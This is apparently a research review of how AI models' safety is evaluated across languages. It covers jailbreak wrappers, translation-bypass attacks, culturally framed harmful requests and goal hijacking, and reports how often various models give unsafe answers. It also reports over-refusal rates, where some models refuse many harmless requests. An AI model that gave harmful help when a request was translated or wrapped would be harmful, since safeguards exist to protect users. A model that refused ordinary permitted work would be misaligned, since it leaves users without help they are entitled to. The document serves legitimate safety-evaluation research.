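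The remaining two parameters are δ, which adjusts for a model that is unusually strong or weak in a language, and α, which reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In an invented example, a model has θ = 3 and a prompt has β = 1, with α = 1 and δ = 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(3 − 1), or 88%. If γ is 0.5 for Javanese, the chance falls to 82% in that language, which reflects a mild weakness across the language. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in Javanese, the chance falls to 38%, which suggests a problem with that particular prompt.

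The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because a harder language gives the same results as a language in which every prompt happens to be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most consistently across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most of the other τ values were small.

Large τ values were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and for requests about theft, property crime and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it did explain some of the extreme values. One translation turned a phrase about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. The researchers' automated check also rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card. In studies that use MultiJail, refusing such a prompt counts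 as safe.

### Models that do worst in English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Averaged over its 16 configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The Bengali rate might have been lower because Grok misunderstood the requests, so they used another model to check its safe answers for signs of incomprehension. Such signs appeared in only 2.2% of cases overall, and after correcting for them, Grok's unsafe rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in each low-resource language. Failed comprehension may explain Qwen3-32B's results in Yoruba, but it doesn't seem to explain Grok's.

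The 22 configurations are not independent, since they include all 16 for Grok, which appear to be four models at four settings each, and all four for DeepSeek, which are one model at four settings. The other two are versions of Claude. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a different test set, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones. A developer therefore can't assume that English is the safest language, or that a result from one test set will hold on another.

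*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also used the MultiJail prompts, with people labelling the answers, and found English to be the safest language for every model. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The differences between languages were not statistically significant for individual models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, and English was its weakest language. This contradiction may be partly noise, but the two studies also used different judges and may have used different versions of DeepSeek.

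Both studies sent the MultiJail prompts without an added jailbreak, although Zhang and colleagues call them "jailbreak prompts". If a real jailbreak made every request equally harder to refuse, whatever the language, it would raise β in their equation by the same amount everywhere, and a model's languages would keep roughly the same order. In the three smallest models tested by Atil and colleagues, the order nearly reversed. To describe those models, the equation would need two values of γ for each language, one for direct requests and one for jailbreaks.

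The XSafety results also suggest that hostile prompts behave differently. Goal hijacking, where the user tries to make a model abandon its earlier instructions, was one of the two prompt types with the largest average τ values. Zhang and colleagues found that one general tendency explained most of the variation in safety on MultiJail, but the evidence for this was borderline on XSafety. A model's general safety score may therefore be a weaker guide to its results on a test that includes attacks.

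### Frontier models in 18 languages

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*, tested models that were at or near the frontier in January 2026. Their multilingual evaluation covers 18 languages, but unlike the studies above, it measures how well models judge whether prompts and answers written by others are safe, not how they respond to harmful requests.

On PolyGuardPrompt, a general safety test in 17 languages, GPT-5.2's scores for judging prompts ranged from 0.84 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. On ML-Bench, which draws on the AI rules of particular countries, its scores ranged from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese. Doubao 1.8 averaged 0.81 on PolyGuardPrompt and 0.33 on ML-Bench. So a model can judge familiar kinds of harm consistently across languages and still apply local rules poorly.

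A model that judges harm accurately may still fail to refuse harmful requests. In recalibration experiments, Aziz and colleagues found that models could often detect harm in low-resource languages without acting on it. The 18 languages also do not include Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba, where other researchers found some of the largest gaps.

Ma and colleagues separately tested the models' own answers, using 30 jailbreak methods and 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.2 did best, but withstood all 30 methods on only 6% of the requests. Under one method, Grok 4.1 Fast answered safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

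This reverses Grok's pattern on direct requests, where Zhang and colleagues found English to be the weakest language. Their sample also included a version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The 3% is an extreme result from a single method, so it is weak evidence of how jailbreaks affect Chinese in general. But a developer who had tested Grok only with direct requests would have had no reason to look for a problem in Chinese.

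### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

A fair comparison of direct and hostile prompts should keep the language and subject the same. Neuwinger and colleagues come closest to this with MSafeTemp, the dataset they used to test open models. They used language models to turn English requests into templates, replacing the harmful details with labelled blanks. They then translated the templates and filled the blanks in several ways.

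For example, one template asks for a message encouraging a group to join an activity. If the activity is bullying a classmate, the model should refuse. A harmless version might ask for a message encouraging the same group to clean a park. If a model refuses both, it may be reacting to the form of the request rather than its content.

Some of the harmful versions use local details, such as a real extremist movement or a slur from the country concerned. About 216,000 prompts in 60 languages come from 200 HarmBench requests and are only for testing. Another 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages come from 2,500 harmful requests taken from the WildGuardMix collection. All but ten of these requests were written as attacks.

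For the hostile version of the test, Neuwinger and colleagues put localised HarmBench requests inside ten jailbreak wrappers, which are standard texts that surround a request. They wrapped harmless requests too. The table gives the results for eight open models, as percentages averaged over languages.

| Model | Unsafe answers: direct | Unsafe answers: wrapped | Harmless requests refused: direct | Harmless requests refused: wrapped |
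|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | <0.1 | 3.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 26.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.9 | 16.6 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 8.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 6.0 | 30.9 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Apertus-8B | 12.2 | 31.8 | 10.2 | 5.3 |

Models that were safer on direct requests were usually safer on wrapped ones (rank correlation 0.81). The main exception is Apertus-v1.5-8B, a Swiss open model. It gave unsafe answers to 1.8% of localised direct requests and 1.9% of ordinary translated ones, but 24.6% of wrapped requests. A developer who tested only with direct requests would have ranked it ahead of Gemma, which gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of wrapped requests.

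The harmless requests help explain the difference. Apertus-v1.5 refused 25.1% of them when they were direct but only 8.7% when they were wrapped, so the wrappers seem to have made it less likely to refuse anything, harmful or not. Wrapping had the opposite effect on Qwen3.5-27B, which gave almost no unsafe answers to wrapped requests but refused 31.1% of the harmless ones, up from 3.5% when they were direct. It probably treats the wrapper itself as a warning sign. That is a sensible response to an attack, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary users, who seldom write that way.

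The refusal rates for harmless requests are also uncertain. Human raters accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because they thought a softened or fictional version was still harmful. If 35% of the wrapped "harmless" requests really were harmful, a perfect model would refuse exactly those and score 35%, slightly more than Qwen's 31.1%. Qwen's true over-refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 48%. GPT-OSS-20B's 56.0% would still imply a true rate of at least 32%.

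### Similar rates, different failures

MSafeTemp allows another comparison, because its requests from HarmBench are direct and almost all of those from WildGuardMix are attacks. For all eight models, the unsafe-response rates on the translated versions of the two sets were within three percentage points of each other. The WildGuardMix attacks are therefore much less effective than the wrappers were against Apertus, and hostile prompts vary widely in difficulty.

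Whether a model is safer in English or in translation can depend on the type of request. Gemma-4-31B gave unsafe answers less often in translation than in English on the direct requests (4.2% compared with 6.5%), but more often on the attack-style requests (3.2% compared with 0.8%). The two sets of requests also differ in subject matter, which might account for some of the change. WildGuardMix has more sexual content, while HarmBench has more misinformation and malicious code.

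Two kinds of prompt can have the same failure rate but expose different weaknesses. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording of a prompt fixed and varied only the details, local and generic details produced unsafe answers about equally often. But of the requests that got an unsafe answer with either kind of detail, only 40–45% got one with both. In one German example, Olmo-3-7B refused five generic requests to organise harassment but complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used its term for naturalised citizens. Someone who lives in Germany could write that request without any interest in jailbreaks, while an attacker translating from English would be unlikely to think of it.

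### Whether one repair covers both

As a simple defence, Atil and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to check its own answer for harm. In Bengali, this cut GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers from 8% to zero for direct requests, and from 82% to 25% with the optimised prompt.

In English, the same instruction cut Llama-3.1-70B's rate on direct requests from 13.5% to 6.5%, but raised its rate with the optimised prompt from 47.5% to 84.5%. Atil and colleagues don't explain the increase. A developer who tested the defence only with direct requests would have released a model that was more vulnerable to the optimised prompt.

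Atil and colleagues also trained a filter to recognise unsafe answers, using only Qwen2.5-7B's answers to direct requests. The filter classifies the answer, so how the user obtained it may not matter. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its best scores were 0.87 for the logic jailbreak and 0.89 for the optimised prompt, but only 0.68 for other models' answers to direct requests. They take this to mean that the filter transfers well to jailbreaks but poorly to other models' answers to direct requests.

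That conclusion is too simple, because the score depends on how common unsafe answers are. About 64% of answers to the optimised prompt were unsafe, so flagging every answer would score about 0.78. About 15% of the other models' answers to direct requests were unsafe, so the same approach would score about 0.26. (Both baselines would be somewhat higher if they included invalid answers, which the filter also had to flag.) The filter beat the baseline in both cases, and by more on direct requests.

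Training on attacks can help with direct requests. Neuwinger and colleagues trained four small open models on the WildGuardMix part of their data, which paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with useful answers. In a second stage, they used direct preference optimisation to teach each model to favour the better of its own sample answers. The table shows the results before training and after both stages. The first two measures use the multilingual HarmBench prompts, which the models had not seen, and the last is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a school mathematics test in English.

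| Model | Unsafe answers to direct requests (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

After training, all four models gave fewer unsafe answers to direct requests, even though almost all of the original harmful prompts in their training data were attacks. The improvement was nearly as large in languages outside the training set as in those inside it. This is encouraging for the robustness framing, because developers might be able to protect ordinary speakers with data collected to stop attackers.

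After training, both Apertus models refused fewer harmless requests, but Olmo refused about seven times as many as before. The first stage of training had raised Olmo's refusal rate for these requests to 28.4%, and the second only partly reversed the increase. All four models also became worse at mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute this to the aggressive first stage and perhaps to the quality of the general examples they mixed in.

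*MULBERE* (2025) also trains against attacks in several languages. Such training would be a natural remedy for Apertus-v1.5, whose main weakness was wrapped requests. But the main training results from Neuwinger and colleagues don't include the wrapped test, so they don't show whether the model's 24.6% rate on that test fell. They also don't show whether training on direct requests alone would protect a model against jailbreaks. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on direct requests and another on jailbreak prompts, then give both copies both tests in languages that weren't used to train either one.

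## How to choose languages and prompts for an evaluation

Under the robustness framing, an evaluator measures how safe a model is for ordinary speakers by sampling what real users write and weighting each language by its use. The security framing is concerned with what an attacker could get out of the model, so the evaluator looks for the worst failure they can find with a stated amount of effort.

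### Sampling what users write

The invented model described earlier receives 70% of its requests in English, 29.8% in Spanish and 0.2% in Amharic, and it answers half of the harmful Amharic ones. If an evaluator draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from its traffic, only about two will be in Amharic. With two, the model has a one-in-four chance of handling both safely, and the evaluator would then miss the problem.

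Stratified sampling avoids this by treating each language as a separate sample:

1. The developer works out each language's share of use, q_l, from the product's logs.
2. The evaluator draws the same number of real harmful requests from every language, say 300.
3. The evaluator sends them to the product as users meet it, with its usual system prompt and filters.
4. The evaluator calculates each language's unsafe-response rate, r_l, and weights it by use to get the average, Σ q_l × r_l.

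With 300 requests per language, the Amharic estimate would usually fall within 6 percentage points of the true 50%. The standard error of the average would rise slightly, from 0.36 to 0.47 percentage points, because English would have 300 requests instead of 700.

The second step is difficult. If one Amharic message in 500 is harmful, someone has to search about 150,000 messages to find 300 harmful ones. A classifier would probably do the searching, and it may miss harm in Amharic for the same reasons that the model does. The sample would then leave out the harmful requests that the model is most likely to answer. Outside researchers also rarely have access to the logs.

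### How many prompts a claim needs

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give some in use. If its true unsafe-response rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The last column of the table shows what it would take to make the same claim separately for 78 languages.

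| Prompts per language | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure | Prompts for 78 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 23,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 234,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 2,340,000 |

If 300 prompts in one language produce no unsafe answers, that supports the claim that the true rate of unsafe answers in that language is under 1%. Supporting a claim of under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such prompts. Published tests are often far smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B on 75 English prompts, so the true rate could still be as high as 4%. The same 75 requests in five other languages produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%). Those 375 answers provide less information than answers to 375 different requests would.

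An overall score of 1.00 can hide unsafe answers in one language. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a safety test with 670 prompts in English and 2,680 across four languages including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and 1.00 overall. These scores are rounded, so anything from 0.995 upwards would appear as 1.00. If each answer is scored as either safe or unsafe, up to 13 of the 2,680 answers could have been unsafe. All 13 could be in one non-English language, in which case 1.9% of the answers in that language would be unsafe.

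The 3/n rule applies only to requests like the ones in the sample. If 300 ordinary Amharic requests produce no harmful answers, the evaluator can say that ordinary Amharic requests rarely produce them. An attacker doesn't draw requests at random, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve.

### Searching for the worst case

A security evaluation starts by setting a limit on the languages, translations, attempts, hours or dollars an attacker can use. Within that limit, the evaluator tries a few prompts in each of many languages, then uses what remains on the languages where the model's safeguards are weakest. There, native speakers can reword requests or change the script. Someone also has to check whether the answers would help an attacker.

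The last step is to retest the language with the highest unsafe-response rate on new requests, because the highest of many noisy results overstates the true rate. If a model's true rate is 5% in each of 78 languages and an evaluator tries 100 prompts in each, the highest observed rate will typically be about 11%, purely by chance. A second test of that language would probably give a rate of around 5%.

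One confirmed success proves that an attack is possible with the stated resources, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers. If the search fails, the evaluator can claim only that this method found nothing with those resources.

Some security tests state the attacker's budget. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the model's outputs and sends a single prompt, without adapting over several turns. Taken strictly, that excludes an attacker who switches to Zulu after a refusal in English. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the budget as the cost in dollars of reliably getting a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. A developer could measure the cost of attacks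 that switch languages in the same way.

### Which languages to include

The robustness framing favours testing languages that many users write in. The security framing also requires testing languages with hardly any users, if the model understands them well enough to help an attacker. To accommodate both, Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, proposes full testing in priority languages, basic testing in a second group, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The criteria for priority include the number of speakers, the presence of threatening groups, and variety of scripts and language families. The brief recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests.

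Evaluators often choose languages for practical reasons instead. In the joint exercise by government AI institutes, Vij and colleagues chose nine languages besides English that covered a range of resource levels and in which the institutes had native expertise. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) picks candidates for future safety tests partly by how much data exists in each African language and how well current models handle it. This approach has some merit for security, but it is a poor guide to speakers' needs. If models handle a community's language badly, that community would wait longest for a safety test, even if many of its members already use chatbots.

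### Why translated test sets fit neither design well

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 test sets, 27 of them for safety. Native speakers had written all the material in only eight of the 37. Two were entirely translated from English, two were entirely synthetic, and the other 25 mixed methods. Seven of the 27 safety sets focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten sets that measured general ability. So a lack of people who can write native safety data doesn't fully explain why it is scarce.

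Translated prompts can be very unlike what native speakers ask. One Telugu prompt in the joint exercise, translated from a Japanese dataset, asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model replied with incomprehensible text about a film star. Few Telugu speakers would ask that question, so the reply is weak evidence of how the model treats them. The translation software also kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so translators had to correct its output heavily.

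A persistent attacker wouldn't settle for the first translation either. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, human translators got harmful answers 77% of the time in multi-turn conversations, compared with 59.5% in automated tests that used Google Translate. The largest increases were in isiXhosa and isiZulu. The human translators may have adapted their wording as well as translated better, but an attacker could do both. Deng and colleagues, however, got slightly more unsafe answers with machine translation than with human translation, so machine translation doesn't always understate the danger. Localised details also have mixed effects. In one comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues, they raised Apertus-8B's unsafe-response rate in all eight languages but lowered the other models' rates in most of those languages.

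Translated prompt sets are better for measuring how well English safety training transfers to other languages. Each request has nearly the same content in every language, so a researcher can attribute more of any difference in results to the language itself. This helps find the cause of a failure, but it doesn't give the failure rate for real users or in the worst case.

### Native framings in West African languages

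For *LSR*, Faruna (2026) wrote prompts directly in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala instead of translating them. Igala has about two million speakers and barely appears in language-technology research. The 14 prompts per language placed harmful requests in familiar settings such as traditional medicine, a royal court or a historical tale. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the matching English prompts, compared with 55% of the prompts in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

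The English prompts, however, were blunt requests with no such setting, so the comparison changes both the language and the framing. A historical or fictional pretext can weaken refusal in English as well. Faruna considers language the dominant factor but doesn't give separate figures for the two. Testing the same framings in English would distinguish their effects.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because the program that marked the answers looked for English phrases such as "I can't". It treated any answer under 20 words as a likely refusal, but it would usually count a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

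With 14 prompts, the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers. Five refusals out of 14 are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 16% to 61%, so the order of the four languages is uncertain. The summary measure, "Refusal Centroid Drift", also contains an error. Faruna defines it as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the language to the rate in English, which gives 0.61 for Igala. The published value is 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%, and the values for the other three languages have the same problem.

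*LSR* supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave harmful answers to culturally framed requests in these languages. Its prompts may be closer to real requests than translated prompts are. But because they reflect one researcher's idea of what speakers would write rather than a sample of real requests, the percentages don't measure how often the model fails for West African users.

### English and Somali refusal in four models

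*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) uses the same requests in both languages, pairing 100 harmful English prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with Somali translations that a native speaker verified. Four open models answered each prompt once, under an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The table shows the number of answers of each kind out of 100. None of the English answers was unclear.

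| Model | English: refused | English: harmful | Somali: refused | Somali: harmful | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Every model refused much less often in Somali, but most of the Somali answers from three of them were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Aya's refusal rate fell by 78 percentage points, yet it gave fewer harmful answers in Somali than in English. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would give a 95% attack success rate against Aya in Somali, when the rate of harmful answers was 4%.

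Dahir also sent the models 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma stayed on topic 62% of the time, Aya 22%, Llama 6% and Qwen never. The refusal gap therefore partly reflects a general inability to hold a conversation in Somali.

Of the 30 harmful Somali answers, only nine were coherent passages of Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. The other 21 included short assertions, broken or repetitive Somali, and technical text full of code. An attacker might still be able to use the code, even in an answer that isn't coherent Somali.

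### Ten models in 79 languages

A much larger study covers English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models under what the paper calls a "translation-bypass threat model", in which a request that is refused in English succeeds in translation. The main measure counts only requests that a model handled safely in English:

Bypass rate in language L = (requests safe in English but unsafe in L) / (requests safe in English)

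Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were largely the same for every model. Translation may explain some of this overlap, because every model could look weak in a language if translations into it tend to fail. Migone found that translation failures affect the ordering of languages shared across models, but that differences between models in the ordering remained after every control.

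The bypass rate excludes requests that already get harmful answers in English, since an attacker doesn't need to translate those. But this also makes models hard to compare. Suppose two models give harmful answers to the same 30 of 100 requests in Zulu. Model A is safe on all 100 in English, so its bypass rate is 30%. Model B gives harmful answers to 20 of those 30 in English as well. Excluding those 20 leaves 10 failures among 80 requests, or 12.5%. Model B looks safer, although it does no better in Zulu and worse in English.

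If the evaluator instead scored both models on the 80 requests that both handled safely in English, the models would tie at 12.5%. In the real study, nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone switched among three conditioning schemes meant to estimate the same quantity, even though no model's answers had changed. The cause may differ from the one in this example, but a buyer choosing between the models should give the rankings little weight.

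The threat model fits the security framing because it describes someone who asks in English, is refused, and then translates the request. The sampling fits less clearly. A mean over many low-resource languages gives the chance of success for an attacker who picks one at random, but a determined attacker would concentrate on the weak families or try several languages. The mean could therefore seriously understate what that attacker can do.

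The bypass rate isn't users' average risk either. It doesn't weight languages by use, and most speakers never ask the model in English first. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in English, its bypass rate in another language is 30%, and 80% of the requests it answers harmfully in English also get harmful answers in that language. A speaker's risk is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%, or 35%. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company's account of a similar test on 210,000 model-prompt pairs, describes translation as a jailbreak open to both everyday users and adversaries. But for everyday users who start in their own language, the bypass rate leaves out the risk from requests that also get harmful answers in English.

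### What human and model judges get wrong

All of these rates depend on who labels the answers. Evaluators usually use another language model, because few can afford people who read dozens of languages. Vij and colleagues compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The safety gap between English and the other languages was at most about 10 to 15%, so in some languages an unchecked judge's errors could have hidden the gap or produced a false one.

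The most common disagreement between the model judge and human annotators was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge accepted. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human annotator did not. In most non-English languages, disagreements were most common on jailbreak prompts, which suggests that model judges are least reliable in the tests that matter most to the security framing.

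The human labels weren't perfect either. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. The right answer could also depend on where the annotator lived. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. By those standards, some of the prompts no longer tested misuse.

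Model judges seem to recognise refusals better than harm. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* describes an audit of 185 answers in which two model judges each agreed with people more on whether a model had refused than on whether its answer was unsafe. The main experiment translated either the part of a prompt that asks for something or the part that names the harmful act, and left the rest in English. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part was in Spanish. The differences for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek were smaller and not statistically reliable. The experiment measured refusals, so even the Mistral result doesn't show that harmful answers changed by the same amount.

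Models also helped filter the prompts for that experiment, which changed what it could measure. The filtering kept 190 of 300 harmful requests. The number about chemical and biological weapons fell from 20 to 3, largely because the model that checked the translations returned no verdict on them. The filtering also removed all 45 copyright requests. The checker had labeled many of these as having lost their original meaning, including 24 that were still in the original English. An evaluator who used such a filter when searching for the worst case could lose the most dangerous requests before testing them.

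Judge models' own safety training also causes missing judgements. In early trials for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70% of a model's judgements on unsafe native-language prompts failed or were blocked. Dahir's judge declined to label 34 of 800 answers, so the native speaker labelled them. Three were harmful answers in Somali, a tenth of all the harmful Somali answers in the study.

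Dahir then checked 74 of the judge's labels and agreed with every one, but only six of those answers were harmful. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, catching all six is compatible with missing up to 39% of harmful answers in general. A useful check of a judge needs plenty of harmful answers in each language, and a random sample from a fairly safe model won't contain enough.

Translating answers into English for the judge, as Deng and colleagues did, can also change the verdict. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared labels with and without translation for 163 answers to requests in Igbo. The labels matched for only 72.4% of the answers, and the share marked harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1% after translation.

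Small judging errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and that the judge misses 30% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The measured rate will be 0.7% + 1.98%, or about 2.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers will be safe. Human reviewers can remove these false alarms by checking every flagged answer. Missed harmful answers are harder to find, and they weaken any claim based on zero failures. With the same judge, 300 prompts with no harmful answers found would support only the claim that the rate of harmful answers is under 1.4%, instead of under 1%.

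### Four figures to report separately

An evaluator can cover both natural distribution shift and adversarial attack by publishing four figures side by side. The table lists these figures for GPT-4 on direct requests, using the 2023 results from Deng and colleagues.

| Figure | Whom it concerns | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by use | All users | Unknown (5.96% with nine languages weighted equally) |
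| Worst-language rate | Speakers of the weakest language, and attackers who keep to one language | 12.70% |
| Any-language rate | Attackers who try every language on the list | 27.30% |
| Search budget | Anyone interpreting the any-language rate | Nine languages, one human translation each, no jailbreak prompt |

The first entry requires real users' requests and data on how much people use each language, which more testing on the same 315 prompts would not provide.

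Readers also need the rate in each language, because pooling languages can understate the gap between them. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four languages, a published difference of 0.12. But English makes up a quarter of the combined prompts, so the other three languages must have averaged about 0.49, which is 0.16 below English.

The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises against reporting a single aggregate score. It recommends separate results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, and method of attack, along with how often raters disagreed. Anyanwu and colleagues would also report how often the model understood the prompt.

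Evaluators should report the search budget alongside the any-language rate, because adding languages can raise that rate but never lower it. A developer that tests 50 languages will probably report a higher rate than one that tests five, even if its model is safer in every language.

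## What error rate is acceptable

A developer that knows how often its model gives harmful answers in each language still has to decide whether those rates are low enough. A rate that looks tolerable under the robustness framing, because it does little harm among ordinary users, can leave an attacker almost certain to succeed.

### Accidents and attacks

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the risks of accidents and attacks need to be estimated differently. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so a developer with enough data can estimate how often common ones will occur, though very rare ones may still surprise them. Attackers keep changing their methods, so past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones. If ordinary users trigger a fault one time in a million, an attacker who controls the trigger may be able to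 exploit it every time. Security researchers therefore tend to plan for the worst case.

A rarely used language can trigger safety failures. Suppose a model never refuses anything in Latin, and one request in a million is in Latin. A product with 100 million requests a day would receive about 100 in Latin, most of them probably for homework, but an attacker could write every request in Latin to avoid refusals.

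Qi and colleagues add that in security research, one successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence. This standard is good for finding weaknesses but poor for deciding whether to release a chatbot, because it gives an insulting reply the same weight as a recipe for nerve gas.

They also describe a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter at all. Critics said the bomb-making instructions people got from jailbroken models were naive and impractical. Security researchers could reply that the safeguard had failed anyway, and that such failures would matter more as models improved. The critics' argument has weakened since 2024. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

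### Expected harm to ordinary users

For each language l, let N_l be the number of requests, h_l the share of them that are harmful, r_l the unsafe-response rate, and s_l the average severity of the harm from an unsafe answer. Then:

Expected harm = Σ N_l × h_l × r_l × s_l

Suppose a model receives 50 million requests a month in English and 100,000 in Khmer. One request in 1,000 is harmful in both languages, and the model answers 0.5% of the harmful requests in English and 20% of those in Khmer. It then gives 250 harmful answers a month in English and 20 in Khmer. If each answer counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 270 units a month.

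However, the severity of failures may differ between languages. A garbled answer probably does less harm than a fluent one, while bad medical advice may do more harm where there are few doctors to correct it.

The formula works well as long as people don't change their behaviour in response to the model. Suppose people learn that harmful requests are more likely to succeed in Khmer, and they switch 10,000 of the harmful English requests to Khmer. The model would then give 200 harmful answers in English and 2,020 in Khmer, about eight times as many in total as before, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who set the acceptable Khmer error rate by counting Khmer speakers would have set it far too high.

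### An attacker's chance over many tries

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, and k the number of tries. If the tries are independent:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the same calculation as for the any-language rate, with tries in place of languages.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
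| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

If a model gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, an attacker with 400 independent tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to about 4%. Even 0.01% may be too high if there are many attackers, because with a hundred such attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 98%.

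A developer who wants a single attacker with 400 tries to have only a 1% chance of success would need a failure rate of about 1 in 40,000. By the 3/n rule, the developer would have to test about 120,000 harmful prompts in each language without any failures to show that a model meets this standard. Neuwinger and colleagues' large HarmBench-based test set has about 3,600 prompts per language. Prompt testing alone therefore can't establish rates this low for most languages, so a developer who needs them has to rely partly on other evidence and defences.

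### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. This can overstate or understate an attacker's strength.

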